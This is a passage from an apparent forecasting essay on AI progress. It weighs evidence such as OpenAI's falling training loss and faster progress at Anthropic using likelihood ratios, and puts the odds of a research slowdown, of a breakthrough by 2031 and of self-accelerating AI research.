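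None of the candidate causes is a new paradigm, and Pachocki says the underlying process stayed the same throughout. The steepest improvement in OpenAI's published record could therefore have come entirely from exploiting an existing paradigm. But OpenAI has not disclosed the methods behind it, so nobody outside the company can rule out a new architecture.

### How far to update

Many people took the plateau in pretraining as a sign that the paradigm was nearing its limits. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* applies the rule that if one result would move a forecast in one direction, the opposite result should move it in the other. The two shifts should be the same size only if both results were equally likely beforehand; otherwise, the less likely result should move the forecast more. Anyone who expected a slowdown because loss was flat in 2025 should have changed their mind considerably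 in 2026.

Likelihood ratios show how much evidence should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50 per cent probability that the record on Epoch AI's index will rise by less than 14 points a year over the next three years. If loss were close to its floor, there might still be a one in five chance of seeing a fall as steep as this year's, because of accumulated research or a measurement fault. Otherwise, the chance might be one in two. The ratio is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which lowers the forecaster's probability to 29 per cent. The other ratios below are rougher judgements of the same kind.

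| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for a slowdown | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption scores for AI papers and patents | 1 | 50% |
| Narrower attention in computer science | 1.2 | 55% |
| Limits on hiring more researchers | 1.3 | 57% |
| Faster progress at Anthropic | 0.7 | 41% |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's loss | 0.4 | 29% |

Disruption scores get a ratio of 1 because they did not detect the change from recurrent networks to transformers and come too late for a three-year forecast. Narrower attention deserves a little weight, but it would follow a breakthrough whether or not progress was about to slow. Multiplying all five ratios gives about 0.44, or a probability of 30 per cent. That is probably too low, since the last two may have the same cause. Leaving out the evidence from Anthropic gives 38 per cent.

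The measures justify smaller changes to the other two forecasts. The chance of another breakthrough by 2031, as Lu and colleagues count breakthroughs, should stay between about 50 and 65 per cent, because neither citations nor keywords are good enough evidence to change it by more than a few points. Someone who had given even odds that AI research would become self-accelerating might now say 60 per cent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If OpenAI published the training compute behind each of its 13 models, that could change all three forecasts more than another decade of disruption scores would.
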